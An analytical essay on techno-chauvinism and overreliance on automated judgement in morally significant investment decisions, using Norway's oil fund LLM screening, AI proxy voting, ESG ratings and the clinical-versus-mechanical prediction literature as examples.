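# Techno-chauvinism and overreliance on automated judgement in morally significant investment decisions

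## What is techno-chauvinism, and how does it differ from overreliance?

Techno-chauvinism is the belief, formed before looking at the evidence, that the technological solution to a problem is the better one. The American data journalist Meredith Broussard coined the word (she writes it "technochauvinism") with schools and self-driving cars in mind, but the belief is also relevant to investment when a decision about capital or shareholder votes depends partly on right and wrong. For example, a pension fund officer may have to decide whether the fund can hold shares in a clothing company. A screening program reads the company's filings and finds no sign of forced labour. The officer marks the company as ethically clean and moves on to the next one.

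We can't tell from that story whether the officer did anything wrong. The program may be right. The officer may have good reasons to trust it, may have none, or may just be in a hurry. Broussard's term "techno-chauvinism" fits only some of these possibilities, though people often use it for all of them.

### Broussard's term and her cases

Broussard, a journalist and former software developer at AT&T Bell Labs, introduced the term in her book *Artificial Unintelligence* (2018). The Living Library's glossary entry *Technochauvinism* condenses her definition to the belief that technology is always the solution. In the Los Angeles Times' *Talking with Meredith Broussard about ‘Artificial Unintelligence’*, she explained that she invented the term because she knew of no word for a bias that ranks the technological solution above every other.

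Chauvinism originally meant blind loyalty to one's own country, and later also the contempt of some men for women. According to the Benton Institute's *Tech Was Supposed to Be Society’s Great Equalizer. What Happened?*, Broussard intended both meanings. Her term criticises the presumption that the most advanced solution is inherently the best, and also the way the software industry treats women. She told Van Ness (2022), in *Getting Curious with Jonathan Van Ness & Meredith Broussard*, that she left computer science because of the sexism. One can accept either criticism without the other, but Broussard thinks they are connected, because a small group of similar people will test a product on themselves, find that it works, and assume that it works for everybody.

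In the book, Broussard builds a model that uses facts such as gender, age and fare class to predict which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic in 1912. According to a press release on Newswise, the model is right 97 percent of the time, and fare is the most important factor. Devitt (2018) concludes in *How probing the Titanic sinking demonstrates the shortcomings of AI* that AI can get things right for the wrong reasons. Broussard draws two lessons. The weaker one is that no statistical prediction will ever be perfect, because people are not statistics. She gives the example of two passengers whose fates depended on how far they jumped from the ship. This is true, but a person guessing from the same passenger list would not have known how far anyone jumped either.

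Her other lesson is much stronger. An insurer could use the model to justify charging first-class passengers less for travel insurance, and Broussard calls this absurd, since it would penalise people for not being rich enough to travel first class. Here the prediction is correct and the price is still unjust. Raising the accuracy from 97 percent to 100 would not help at all. (Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, had drawn a related line between calculation and judgement in the 1970s.)

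The case of the Philadelphia schools concerns a more ordinary problem, a shortage of textbooks. Broussard (2014) first described in *The Atlantic* how she tried and failed to repair her local schools with big data. She told Van Ness that she originally planned to write an impressive computational system to help children pass the state's standardised tests. Then she noticed that the companies behind the tests also publish the textbooks, which contain the material pupils need, but the children did not have these books. According to figures the Public Interest Law Center took from her investigation, the average school had only 27 percent of the titles in the district's recommended curriculum.

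The district was supposed to have a central digital system for tracking textbooks. Broussard agreed with The Verge (2018) that it failed because nobody was collecting the data. Such a system needs someone paid to keep the details right, which costs more than people expect. Heath (2021) notes in *Meredith Broussard, Artificial Unintelligence* that, according to the book, some schools owned the right textbooks, but their records were out of date and the new books sat unopened in closets.

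This case does not fit the definition neatly. The district could not afford the missing books, and less enthusiasm for computers would not have freed up the whole sum. Broussard also found the shortage through what she calls a computational journalism investigation, so a computer was part of the solution. She complains that schools spent heavily on classroom technology, used it badly, and gave too little to traditional methods. She is also fairly careful in applying the label. She calls One Laptop per Child, a programme that sent cheap laptops to poor schools without enough technical support or lesson plans in local languages, "definitely technochauvinism". She declined to apply the term to the Common Core, a set of American school standards that she finds impenetrable.

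Broussard restated the idea in *Splitting the Cookie*, an essay adapted from *More than a Glitch* (2023). She now defines techno-chauvinism as a bias in favour of *computational* solutions, based on an a priori assumption that computers are better than humans. She adds that this is really a claim that the people who make and program computers are better than other humans. To show what the bias misses, she describes two children with one cookie. A computer would give each child half. In practice the cookie breaks into a big half and a little half, and the young Broussard would offer her brother the choice of the evening's television programme in return for the big one. She concludes that mathematical fairness and social fairness are different, and that computers can calculate only the first.

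That last clause is dated as a statement about machines, because a chatbot can propose the television bargain. But the bargain was fair because both children agreed to it, and a chatbot can't make it fair just by proposing it. The same essay lists things that algorithms "can't" do, including grading essays and replacing teachers, and newer systems may overturn items on that list one at a time. The definition doesn't depend on the list, because it concerns how people choose their tools, and they can choose badly however good the tools become.

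### Solutionism, optimism, dogmatism

A related term is technological solutionism, from Evgeny Morozov's *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). *Competing narratives in AI ethics* (Watson, Mökander and Floridi, 2024) summarises his view as being that solutionists regard all human affairs as ripe for optimisation and wrongly idolise efficiency. The solutionist therefore goes wrong before choosing any tool. At the pension fund, a solutionist turns "should we profit from this company?" into "how quickly can we clear this list?" A techno-chauvinist may understand the first question and be wrong only about who, or what, should answer it. Balakrishnan, in *More Than a Glitch ft. Meredith Broussard*, adds that Broussard's term describes technology as recreating past injustices, whereas those who sell technology describe it as forward-looking. This fits Broussard's 2023 book better than her 2018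 definition, which doesn't mention history.

Techno-optimism is a claim about how things go on the whole. The philosopher John Danaher, whose analysis Watson and colleagues adopt, breaks it into four premises: the relevant facts can be assembled, there are values by which to assess them, the assessment is positive on balance, and technology plays a crucial role in making it positive. These premises don't determine which screening method the pension fund should use. Someone optimistic about the next century can be very selective about software, and an officer who expects AI to leave the world worse off may still approve the clothing company because "the computer has checked it".

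"Sociotechnical dogmatism" is Watson and colleagues' umbrella term for narratives that share traits with all of these. Someone who holds it in its full form accepts Danaher's four premises without compromise and also believes that efforts to restrict or slow down technology are misguided in the long run and possibly harmful. Techno-chauvinism doesn't include this political view. A person could believe that computers always do things better and still want strict laws about who may own them.

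Watson and colleagues contrast dogmatism with "sociotechnical scepticism", a family of narratives that emphasise the harms of technology. The milder versions doubt that the benefits outweigh the harms, or that technology does much to determine outcomes. Broussard belongs in this group because she attacks the technological premise. The strong versions deny that there are objective facts to assemble or any standard by which one state of affairs is better than another. This makes it hard to criticise the screening program, because if there is no fact of the matter about forced labour at the clothing company, the program cannot have got it wrong.

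### The belief and the behaviour

In a review of *Artificial Unintelligence*, Heath writes that Broussard "names this overreliance on technology 'technochauvinism'". Technochauvinism and overreliance can occur separately, although it is natural to equate them as Heath does.

Overreliance is a behaviour. A person over-relies on a machine by following its output when the output is wrong and the person's own judgement, or a feasible check, would have been right. Suppose that one of the clothing company's suppliers did use forced labour, and that a ten-minute search would have turned up a public report of it. Then the officer over-relied. But the officer may have done so out of haste, with sixty names to clear by Friday, rather than out of techno-chauvinism. The same officer might say that the analyst down the corridor is far better at this than any program.

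A person can also be a techno-chauvinist without over-relying on technology. For example, a trustee who has never used the program may believe that software is objective and insist that the fund replace its analysts with it. A techno-chauvinist could even follow the program every day for years without ever over-relying on it, if the program happened to be right.

The distinction matters in practice because good evidence that analysts catch more cases than the program might change the trustee's mind, but it would not help the officer, who already agrees and still has sixty names to get through. One also cannot infer from the number of mistakes in a fund's files how many of its staff are techno-chauvinists.

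*Underreliance* is the opposite of overreliance, as when the program correctly flags a company and the officer wrongly overrules it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it, or to miss whatever the automation did not report. Officers at the fund could miss forced labour this way, since "no sign of forced labour" may mean only that the program had no document in which to find one. *Algorithm aversion* is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm does as well or better.

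Automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies, whereas overreliance and underreliance are errors. Counting errors requires knowing the right answer, which is why experimenters like tasks whose answers they already have. Whether a supplier used forced labour has a right answer that can be known, at least in principle. Whether the fund ought to sell its shares is harder, and anyone who alleges overreliance in that decision needs to explain what the right answer was.

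The screening program may well be a *large language model* (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can read documents, summarise them and give advice in ordinary language. In *An AI Diagnosed Her with Breast Cancer* (2023), Broussard told Vo that developers feed a great deal of data into a computer, which makes a model of the mathematical patterns in it, and that the model then generates new language. She also objected that such models are frozen in time; the free version of ChatGPT had no information from after September 2021. Objections to a particular product can quickly become outdated, and an editor's note on the same page already mentions that a paid version would have up-to-date search results.

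A *human in the loop* is a person who must act before a machine's output takes effect. Broussard told The Verge that she is most optimistic about systems with a human in the loop, as opposed to autonomous ones, which run without human intervention. But the pension fund in the example already has a human in the loop, the officer, because the clothing company's status did not change until the officer marked it clean.

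### A test for techno-chauvinism

Few people hold techno-chauvinism in its pure form, the belief that the technological solution is *always* better. Watson and colleagues concede that few people fully accept strong versions of either of their two narratives, dogmatism and scepticism. They offer these as ideal types, deliberately one-sided sketches that help to sort claims. The investor Marc Andreessen comes close to pure techno-chauvinism in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he writes that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology", but even he limits the claim to material problems.

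Techno-chauvinism is better understood as a default than as a belief. Broussard told The Verge that executives who decide to use technology are not thinking about utopia. Someone may sincerely deny throughout their career that technology is always better, yet still choose software without asking whether it is any good at the task. Techno-chauvinism is therefore present in a single decision when a person prefers the machine without comparing it with the alternative for that task.

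The Mercatus Center's *Is It "Techno-Chauvinist" and "Anti-Humanist" to Believe in the Transformative Potential* argues that no such comparison makes sense. Broussard's definition, which the essay takes from a newspaper column, contrasts technology with "the people-based solution". The essay replies that people make technology to solve their problems, so technological solutions *are* people-based. This criticism of the wording is fair, and it is close to Broussard's own remark in 2023 that claims for computers are really claims for their makers. But the comparison still makes sense, because the fund is choosing between two arrangements of people and tools, rather than between technology and humanity. One arrangement might be a program's verdict with an officer's tick, and the other an analyst with a telephone and a list of trade unions. Watson and colleagues similarly point out that the usual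 alternative to an algorithm is a bureaucracy with its own rules and biases, rather than one wise individual.

Comparing the two arrangements means, at a minimum, trying both on the same kind of case and judging them by standards fixed beforehand. The fund could take fifty companies whose labour record investigators have already established and see which arrangement gets more of them right. Broussard did something like this on a very small scale when she ran her own mammograms through an open-source AI, after her doctors had found her breast cancer. She told Vo that the AI did detect the cancer, but produced only a circle on a flat image and a score between zero and one, where she had expected a diagnosis based on her whole medical record. One patient proves little about cancer detection, but her approach was right, and she reported plainly both that the AI had worked and that it had given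 her less than she expected.

The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, a proposed American law, would have made part of this compulsory. According to Watson and colleagues, it would have required organisations that deploy a new algorithm to describe how they currently make decisions and explain what the algorithm was meant to improve.

The test should not require officers to run a new comparison themselves if an existing one covered a similar task. Nobody needs to test a calculator against mental arithmetic before adding up a portfolio, because other people made that comparison long ago and the task has not changed. Passing the test does not rule out overreliance. If the program beat the analysts on the fifty companies, the officer's general trust in it is reasonable, but the officer may still have been wrong to skip a ten-minute search on the fifty-first.

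An unexamined preference for humans fails the same test. A trustee who insists that a person must read every report because a machine could never understand labour rights, but has never checked what a tired reader notices by the end of the pile, makes the techno-chauvinist's mistake in reverse. A trustee who says that someone must answer for the decision is in a different position, because that reason does not depend on who reads better. Broussard's principle in *Splitting the Cookie*, that we should use the right tool for the task, which is sometimes a computer and sometimes not, passes the test. Some of her other statements do less well. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) said that her animus against automation often took her over the top, and noted her insistence that self-driving cars will never be safe. No comparison on any task could support that claim, because it covers machines that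 nobody has built yet.

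## Which investment decisions are moral ones, and what do machines now do in them?

The pension fund officer was deciding whether to hold shares in a clothing company, which is the kind of decision most people first associate with ethical investing. There are at least four other kinds, and machines are used more in some than in others.

### Five kinds of decision

*Exclusion* means refusing to hold a company's securities because of what the company makes or does. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the state's oil and gas income abroad, refuses to own tobacco producers however well they treat their workers. It has also excluded companies for their conduct. According to its *Work under the various criteria*, the Council on Ethics, which advises the fund, recommended in 2025 that the fund exclude five Israeli banks for helping to finance settlements in the West Bank. The Council also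 recommended excluding the American company Caterpillar because the Israeli military used modified versions of its bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property illegally.

An investor can also keep the shares and put pressure on the company. In 2023 the Norwegian fund placed two companies under observation because of their partnership with a state-owned telecoms firm in Myanmar, where government surveillance of the network threatened human rights. The Council on Ethics met the companies several times in 2025, and they reported that they had separated their organisation and finances from the state firm and set up regular human rights checks. Selling the shares gives up this influence, but keeping them means continuing to profit from the company in the meantime.

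Shareholders also elect directors and vote on executive pay and on resolutions that other shareholders propose, such as a request that a retailer publish where its cotton comes from. Someone who would never sell the retailer's shares over cotton may still have to vote for or against the request.

In impact finance, which aims at a social benefit as well as a return, investors often choose among good projects. A community lender with money for one loan may have to choose between a clinic and a bakery that would employ twelve people. Neither applicant has done anything wrong, so the lender can't decide by excluding wrongdoers.

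Finally, an adviser may have to match a portfolio to a client's values. If the client objects to gambling but not to beer, the adviser's own view of beer doesn't matter.

All five could be treated as ordinary investing if people cared about ethics only as a clue to future profits. *Moral Investing* (Rubaltelli et al., 2015) found in four experiments that some investors want to be true to their values as well as make money. Four experiments can't show how common such investors are among people with a pension at stake. But if there are any, a program that finds them the most profitable shares does only part of what they want.

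### Four steps

Each of these decisions has four steps: gathering facts, applying a standard to them, weighing conflicting values, and deciding in one's own name. In the Caterpillar case, the facts were which machines the company supplied, through whom, and what happened to them afterwards. The standard was whether there was an unacceptable risk that the company contributed to serious violations of people's rights in war.

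The word "contributed" is hard to apply. According to the Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025*, the government committee that laid the foundation for the fund's ethical guidelines concluded that an investor is complicit only if the wrong was reasonably foreseeable and had a systematic or causal link to the company's operations. A later committee took "contribution" in its ordinary sense and extended it to wrongs in the supply chain. The two readings could lead to different judgements on the same facts.

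Some standards need much less interpretation. A mining or power company comes under the Norwegian coal criterion if it gets at least 30 percent of its income from thermal coal or extracts more than 20 million tonnes of it a year, which anyone can check with a spreadsheet. Somebody had to choose 30 percent instead of 20, but they did so once, in public, and nobody has to choose again for each company.

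Weighing is needed when the standard doesn't settle the matter, or when people disagree about the standard itself. The Norwegian fund, for example, wants to avoid contributing to serious wrongs, but it also pays for about a quarter of the country's public spending. Someone who decides in their own name commits to an answer and is available to defend it. After the fund sold its Caterpillar shares, the US State Department said it was "very troubled", and the Norwegians who had made the decision had to answer for it.

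In practice the steps overlap. Campaign groups and the UN human rights office publish lists of companies that operate in the occupied West Bank. The Council on Ethics finds these lists useful but hasn't recommended excluding every company on them. Many include companies whose links to the conflict have ended, whereas the Norwegian guidelines require a close, ongoing link. In some cases the Council couldn't verify that a company did the listed business. Investors need to check a machine's flags in the same way, because a flag may rest on a different standard from their own.

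### What the Norwegian fund's machines do

Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, manages the fund through its investment arm, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM). The fund held shares in 7,201 companies at the end of 2025. According to Reuters' *Norway's wealth fund using AI to screen for ESG risks*, it was then worth about $2.2 trillion and owned about 1.5 percent of all listed stocks. NBIM's environmental, social and governance (ESG) risk team began using Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic, in November 2024.

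In 2025 NBIM deployed LLMs to screen every company on its first day in the equity portfolio. The models scan public information about the company, including material that commercial data providers don't usually cover. If they find signs of trouble on any of a set of key themes, they search further and write a summary. Each day staff receive risk assessments of the previous day's investments, so within 24 hours of a purchase they can learn that a company may have links to forced labour, corruption or fraud.

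NBIM reports that this information had often not reached the international media or the data providers' alerts, and that the tools are most useful for smaller companies in emerging markets, where a scandal may appear only in a local-language newspaper. The Council on Ethics describes the same gap from its own experience. More than half of the fund's companies are in Asia, but they make up only 18 percent of its value, and firms that sell news monitoring concentrate on the large Western companies that most of their customers care about. The Council adds that AI offers new opportunities to fill this gap. Wanting a tool for that purpose is reasonable and is not techno-chauvinism.

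Norges Bank Investment Management writes that "in multiple instances" it identified and sold such investments before the wider market reacted, and so avoided potential losses, but it does not say how many. It reports that all its risk monitoring in 2025 led it to sell or avoid 58 companies. Checks on companies entering the fund's benchmark index accounted for 17 of these, daily news monitoring for 18, studies of particular markets and sectors for 22, and the quarterly review of the whole portfolio for one. It is unknown how many of the 58 were first flagged by an LLM.

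NBIM says "we always review the information" before making an investment or risk decision, so someone at the fund checks a flag before a sale. The account of the AI screening doesn't include that person's role, how long a review takes or how often reviewers reject a flag. Since the screening belongs to the risk monitoring department, the reviewers are presumably its analysts, perhaps together with the portfolio managers. A sale of this kind is an ordinary investment decision and doesn't need a recommendation from the Council on Ethics.

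### A financial test for moral wrongs

When NBIM uses AI to screen for forced labour, it is looking for *financially material* risk, meaning risk large enough to affect what the investment is worth, so the screening does not automate a moral decision. NBIM describes its risk-based sales as financially motivated and measures their results in kroner. In 2024, for example, it declined to buy a small agricultural producer that showed signs of fraudulent reporting, tax evasion and money laundering. It credits the decision with 52 million kroner of excess return in 2025, because the company did worse than the market.

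Nineteen of the 58 divestments in 2025 come under the heading of human rights, but this describes the source of the risk, and the reason for selling is still financial. Usually this makes no difference, because a company caught using forced labour may lose customers, face lawsuits and see its share price fall. But if the LLM finds forced labour at a small supplier in a country where no regulator is interested and no customer will hear of it, the financial objection to owning the company almost disappears, even though the moral objection is as strong as before. An analyst applying NBIM's test correctly could then keep the shares.

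The fund's figures also show the difference between the two tests. Norges Bank Investment Management calculates that its risk-based divestments have added 0.68 percentage points to the cumulative return on its shares since 2012. The separate *ethical* exclusions have lowered the return on the benchmark by 2.42 percentage points since 2006, mainly because the fund couldn't own weapons manufacturers. An investor who thinks only about money has no reason to keep paying that. (Excluding companies for their conduct, as opposed to their products, has actually raised the return, so ethics and profit don't always conflict.)

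The LLM has taken over much of the fact-gathering. It also applies a standard to a small extent, since flagging a link to forced labour requires some criterion for what counts as one. The fund says that people judge whether the risk is financially material. Weighing profit against other values is not part of the LLM's task or its reviewer's, because the test is purely financial. In Norway, that weighing has happened elsewhere.

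### The Council on Ethics

Until November 2025, ethical exclusions went through a separate process. The finance ministry wrote the guidelines, and Parliament endorsed the principles behind them. The Council on Ethics, whose members the ministry appoints, investigated companies and made recommendations to the Executive Board of Norges Bank, which made the decisions and usually followed the advice. After the fund had sold its holdings in a company, the Council published its full reasoning so that other investors could use it.

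The Council on Ethics works on a very different scale from the LLM, with a staff of nine and a budget of 20.3 million kroner in 2025. It reports that it worked on 395 cases involving 363 companies that year, contacted 76 companies and recommended 17 exclusions. It starts much as NBIM does, with monitoring services and databases, and also hears from organisations and individuals. Norges Bank can also forward information to the Council, so a flag that doesn't matter financially might still reach it.

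For its study of shoe manufacturers, the Council on Ethics used factory inspections and interviews with employees. In India, its investigators examined companies where internal migrants made up 90 percent of the workforce and almost none had a formal contract. The Council has learned from such work that companies with good written policies don't necessarily follow them. An LLM that reads public documents will find the policies easily, but it will find the working conditions only if somebody has already written about them. The Council has the same problem in the Gulf states, where it relies on journalists and NGOs because security concerns prevent it from commissioning on-site investigations.

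NBIM can act within days of a flag, faster than the Council could, because it needs no proof to sell. If the suspicion turns out to be false, the fund has lost a little return and can buy the shares back. The Council used to accuse companies publicly of contributing to war crimes or corruption, and some of its investigations took years. It is reasonable to demand more evidence for an accusation than for a sale, although nobody learns about the workers when the fund sells quietly.

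On 4 November 2025 Norway's Parliament asked for a review of the fund's ethical framework, and three days later the ministry replaced the guidelines with interim ones. Parliament feared that the Council might recommend excluding Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft for services to the Israeli government, according to GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles*. The fund's holdings in the three companies were worth $103 billion.

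The Council on Ethics reports that it still assesses companies against the same criteria with the same methods, but it now shares the results with Norges Bank as "risk assessments" and no longer advises exclusion or observation. GlobalCapital therefore went too far in writing that Parliament had voted to "suspend" the Council, as did other press reports that describe its role as shelved. The Council's *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025* explains that it intends to apply the same threshold as before when deciding whether to send an assessment. It doesn't publish the assessments. It sent one in the last weeks of 2025, about a company with ties to West Bank settlements.

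The more important restriction is that, under the interim guidelines, Norges Bank may reverse old exclusions but may not make new ones on ethical grounds. The Council still exists, and the bank can take its information into account when it talks to companies as a shareholder. By October 2026, the new arrangement had produced no divestments, according to MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*.

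### What the review concluded

The review committee delivered its report on 15 October 2026. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), from the business school where one committee member teaches, summarises the proposals. If the Council finds a risk of serious ethical breaches, Norges Bank should as a rule first try to influence the company as an owner, and could still exclude it if that fails. The Council would stay independent and continue to assess the risk, but Norges Bank would choose the response. The committee also wants the fund to keep publishing which companies it excludes and why.

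One proposal would change the standard itself. The fund currently refuses to own companies that make nuclear weapons. The committee would let it own those based in nuclear-weapon states that are allied with Norway and belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The committee cites a changed security situation and the importance of NATO's nuclear deterrent, not new facts about any manufacturer, so it has weighed the same considerations again and reached a different answer.

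Svein Richard Brandtzæg, who chairs the Council, has said he will resign if the government adopts the proposals. In ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026), he argues that the old model made exclusions consistent and predictable and helped keep politics out of them. He says the new model would turn the Council into an advisory group with no power. This is a little overstated, since the Council only ever gave advice. But the board usually followed that advice, and a recommendation to exclude is much harder to ignore than a description of a risk.

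The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, makes a serious counterargument. He told Reuters that ten companies now make up more than a fifth of the value of the fund's shares, so a single exclusion can have much greater consequences than it used to. If an exclusion could affect the welfare state, it seems reasonable for people who answer to voters to have a say in it. But that would support giving the decision to Parliament more clearly than giving it to a central bank. None of this is settled, and the government plans to present its own proposals in spring 2027.

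Politicians paused the ethical exclusions for political and financial reasons unrelated to LLMs, so LLM screening didn't replace the Council, although it arrived in the same year. Together, the two changes have an awkward effect. While the pause lasts, the fund can still sell a company over forced labour if that labour threatens its returns, but it can't exclude one just because forced labour is wrong.

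On 24 March 2026, the fund's representatives announced that it would in future let AI make decisions about certain investments, according to doi.dk's *Norwegian oil fund will let AI make investment decisions in the future* (2026). If those decisions include sales after a forced labour flag, AI would also take over the reviewer's role.

### Votes, ratings, loans and portfolios

In shareholder voting, machines once supplied information and now recommend how to vote. A large asset manager votes at thousands of meetings, most of them within a few months, and for decades many managers have paid firms called *proxy advisers* to study the meetings and recommend votes. In January 2026 JPMorgan Asset Management stopped using these firms for its American votes. The Wall Street Journal reported that an in-house AI system, Proxy IQ, would analyse data from more than 3,000 company meetings and give recommendations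 to the portfolio managers.

The portfolio managers still decide, but a recommendation contains a moral judgement that the Norwegian fund's flags leave to the reader. After seeing a flag that a retailer may buy cotton picked by forced labourers, the reader still has to work out what to do about it. A recommendation to vote against the cotton resolution already includes a view on how much the workers matter compared with the cost of finding out. A manager who reads only the recommendation may not notice that there was a trade-off.

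The old system had this problem too, since one adviser's opinion evidently counted for a lot. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) had spent three years urging simpler share awards for American chief executives when the adviser Institutional Shareholder Services changed its policy in 2025. In NBIM's view, the change removed a key obstacle for companies that agreed with it. Bringing the recommendations in-house could be an improvement if the manager's own staff set the voting policy and can explain it. Human attention is limited under either system. In 2025, NBIM's portfolio managers took part in voting decisions at 613 companies, which made up 64 percent of the equity portfolio's value but fewer than a tenth of its companies.

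An *ESG rating* is a score of a company's environmental, social and governance record or risks, which a data provider sells to investors. Software can now read the filings and news reports and calculate the score. It gathers facts, applies a standard and, because the result is a single number, weighs different concerns against each other. Somebody has to decide how many points a company loses for abusing its workers and how many it gains for cutting its emissions. Providers set these points differently, and they often give the same company different ratings.

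Even a simple category contains choices of this sort. NBIM reports the share of its portfolio in "climate solutions", using a definition from the data provider MSCI. A company qualifies if its low-carbon products avoid more emissions than its operations and products cause. The definition is sensible for measuring emissions, but a solar panel manufacturer that used forced labour could meet it.

An investor can use a rating as information or let it determine the decision. An analyst who reads the score along with the evidence behind it is using it as information. If a fund's rules say to sell everything that scores below 40, the score determines the outcome in each case, and nobody needs to look at the company. The people who wrote the rule made a decision, as the Norwegians did with coal. But a citizen can understand what the 30 percent in the coal criterion measures and object to it, whereas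 it is much harder to know what one has agreed to in choosing 40.

In impact finance, people may not notice that a machine has made a decision at the start of the process. Suppose that the community lender receives 400 applications, an LLM scores them against the lender's stated aims, and the loan committee reads the 40 with the highest scores. The committee can reject the machine's recommendation of those 40, but the machine has already decided against the other 360. If the model favours fluent English and tidy spreadsheets, the clinic's application may never reach the committee, and the members will sincerely believe that they chose among all the applicants. Some digital lenders have no committee, and a person who applies for a small loan by phone may get the answer from a scoring model within minutes.

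An automated adviser that matches portfolios to clients' values usually begins with a questionnaire. It then recommends a portfolio for the client to approve or, if the client has given it authority to trade, makes the decision itself. A client who objects to gambling but not to beer is easy to serve until a brewery in the portfolio buys a chain of casinos. A program with authority to trade then has to sell or keep the shares, and the client may first hear about it in the annual statement.

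## When is it reasonable to trust the machine over the person?

It is reasonable to prefer a machine that has done better than people at the same task in a fair comparison. Researchers have run such comparisons for about a century, mostly in medicine, psychology and criminal justice. The machine has usually done at least as well as the expert, even when it was only a sum worked out on paper.

### Formulas against experts

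In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed early comparisons of two ways of combining information to see which predicts better. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) define the *clinical* method as human judgement based on informal thought and sometimes discussion, so an investment committee that talks a case over is still using this method. The *mechanical* method puts the same information through a formal procedure, such as an equation.

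The oldest study in Meehl's book concerned parole. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored each prisoner 0 or 1 on 21 facts, such as his age and whether he had ever held a job, and added up the scores. Burgess then compared his predictions with those of two prison psychiatrists for men who had come before the Illinois Parole Board. Of the men the formula predicted would keep to their parole, 86 percent did, compared with 85 and 80 percent for the psychiatrists. Of the men it predicted would violate parole, 51 percent did, compared with 30 and 51 percent. The formula beat the better psychiatrist by one percentage point on the first measure and tied on the second, but it made a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain" in hard cases.

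*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of human health and behaviour in a meta-analysis. Mechanical prediction was about 10 percent more accurate on average and substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Recht counts 136 predictions in the data, with clinicians doing substantially better in under 6 percent. In a later meta-analysis of 48 predictions (Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006), 52 percent favoured statistical methods, 10 percent favoured clinicians, and the rest were about even. The formula is therefore usually either modestly more accurate than the person or about as accurate. When the two are about equally accurate, a fund can reasonably choose the formula because it is cheaper, or the person because a person can telephone the company.

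The reviews also suggest where people go wrong. According to Kuncel (2013), people are effective at collecting information but less effective at combining it into a decision. The pension fund has the opposite arrangement, in which the program collects the information and the officer combines it. The fund has a good reason for this, because no officer can read as much as a program. But it can't assume that the officer's final judgement makes the decision more accurate.

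### Why the formula does so well

Recht argues that the result is true almost by definition once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score. Suppose that 100 clothing companies look identical in the fund's data, and investigators later find forced labour at 20 of them. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for forced labour, 0 for none), so a lower score is better. A forecast of 20 percent for every company scores 0.16 on average, and a forecast of zero for every company scores 0.20. An officer who flags 20 companies on a hunch, and does no better than chance, scores about 0.32.

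If a share *q* of the group has the outcome, the average score for a forecast *p* is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The best forecast is therefore the rate for similar cases, and counting is a good way to estimate a rate. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of score determines the best procedure.

An officer can still do better than the machine by knowing something that isn't in the data. In Meehl's example, a table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. An officer who hears from a trade union that a supplier locks its workers in at night has the same kind of information. Meehl accepted that people notice such things, but argued that we should count how often a person who says "this one is different" turns out to be right, and ignore the person if the table still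 has the better record.

The old formulas could use only what somebody had already coded for them. An LLM can find a report of the locked doors in a local newspaper without being told to look for them, so the claim that only a person will notice the unusual case is much weaker than it was in 1954. But the evidence in favour of formulas doesn't automatically extend to LLMs. Burgess based his totals on what had happened to parolees. If an LLM reports a 20 percent risk of forced labour, that number may not come from any count of similar companies, so the fund has to test it against known cases before relying on it.

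Even a well-built formula goes out of date when the world changes. Recht notes that some medical risk scores stay the same for decades even though they lose accuracy within years. A formula trained to detect forced labour among cotton suppliers in one country may miss it after production moves to another.

Recht also objects that the people affected by a decision care about their own case, not the average. This objection is strong for a prisoner at a parole hearing but weaker when the fund is looking for forced labour, because the workers at every supplier on the list are individuals too, and the method that is more accurate on average gets fewer of their cases wrong.

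### Two officers, one file

The case for machines rests on their consistency as well as their average accuracy. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, used the word *noise* for unwanted variation in judgements that ought to agree, as distinct from bias, which is the average error. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes an investment firm that asked all its analysts to value the same company from the same accounts. They were supposed to be using the same methods, yet any two analysts' valuations differed by 44 percent on average.

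People who run organisations don't expect experts to disagree as much as they do. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median guess among 828 senior executives was that experts' judgements would vary by 10 percent. At one insurance company, the median difference was 55 percent between underwriters pricing identical policies and 43 percent between adjusters settling identical claims.

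Noise and bias of the same size do equal damage to accuracy. If one officer's risk estimates are right on average but typically miss by 20 points in either direction, and a program's estimates are always 20 points too high, their mean squared errors are the same. *Noise* argues that noise is also a source of injustice, citing a study in which criminal sentences averaged seven years and those of two randomly chosen judges differed by an average of 3.5 years. The clothing company has a similar complaint if the fund excludes it because its file went to the strict officer rather than the lenient one. A company has no right to any particular investor's money, so its complaint is weaker than a prisoner's, unless the fund publishes its accusation. The supplier's workers also have a complaint if the fund acts on their treatment only when the strict officer reviews the file.

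Not all disagreement is noise, however. Sibony and Sunstein divide noise into differences in general severity, in one person's judgement from day to day, and in how people rank particular cases. They think the last kind, which reflects people's values and tastes, is often the largest. If two officers disagree about whether a factory had locked doors, at least one is wrong. But when they disagree about whether a company that has since unlocked them deserves another chance, the fund may need to hear the disagreement, and a program that gives every officer the same answer would hide it.

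Sibony and Sunstein call algorithms noise-free because the same inputs should produce the same outputs. This is true of an equation, but an LLM often chooses its words partly at random, so it can give the same file different verdicts on two runs. The fund can easily measure this variation by running each file ten times. An officer's inconsistency is harder to measure because the officer will remember having read the file before. The fund can also reduce noise without a machine by having several officers judge a file independently and taking the average, which cancels out much of the scatter. Noise is therefore a good reason not to rely on one unaided officer, but a weaker reason to replace officers with software.

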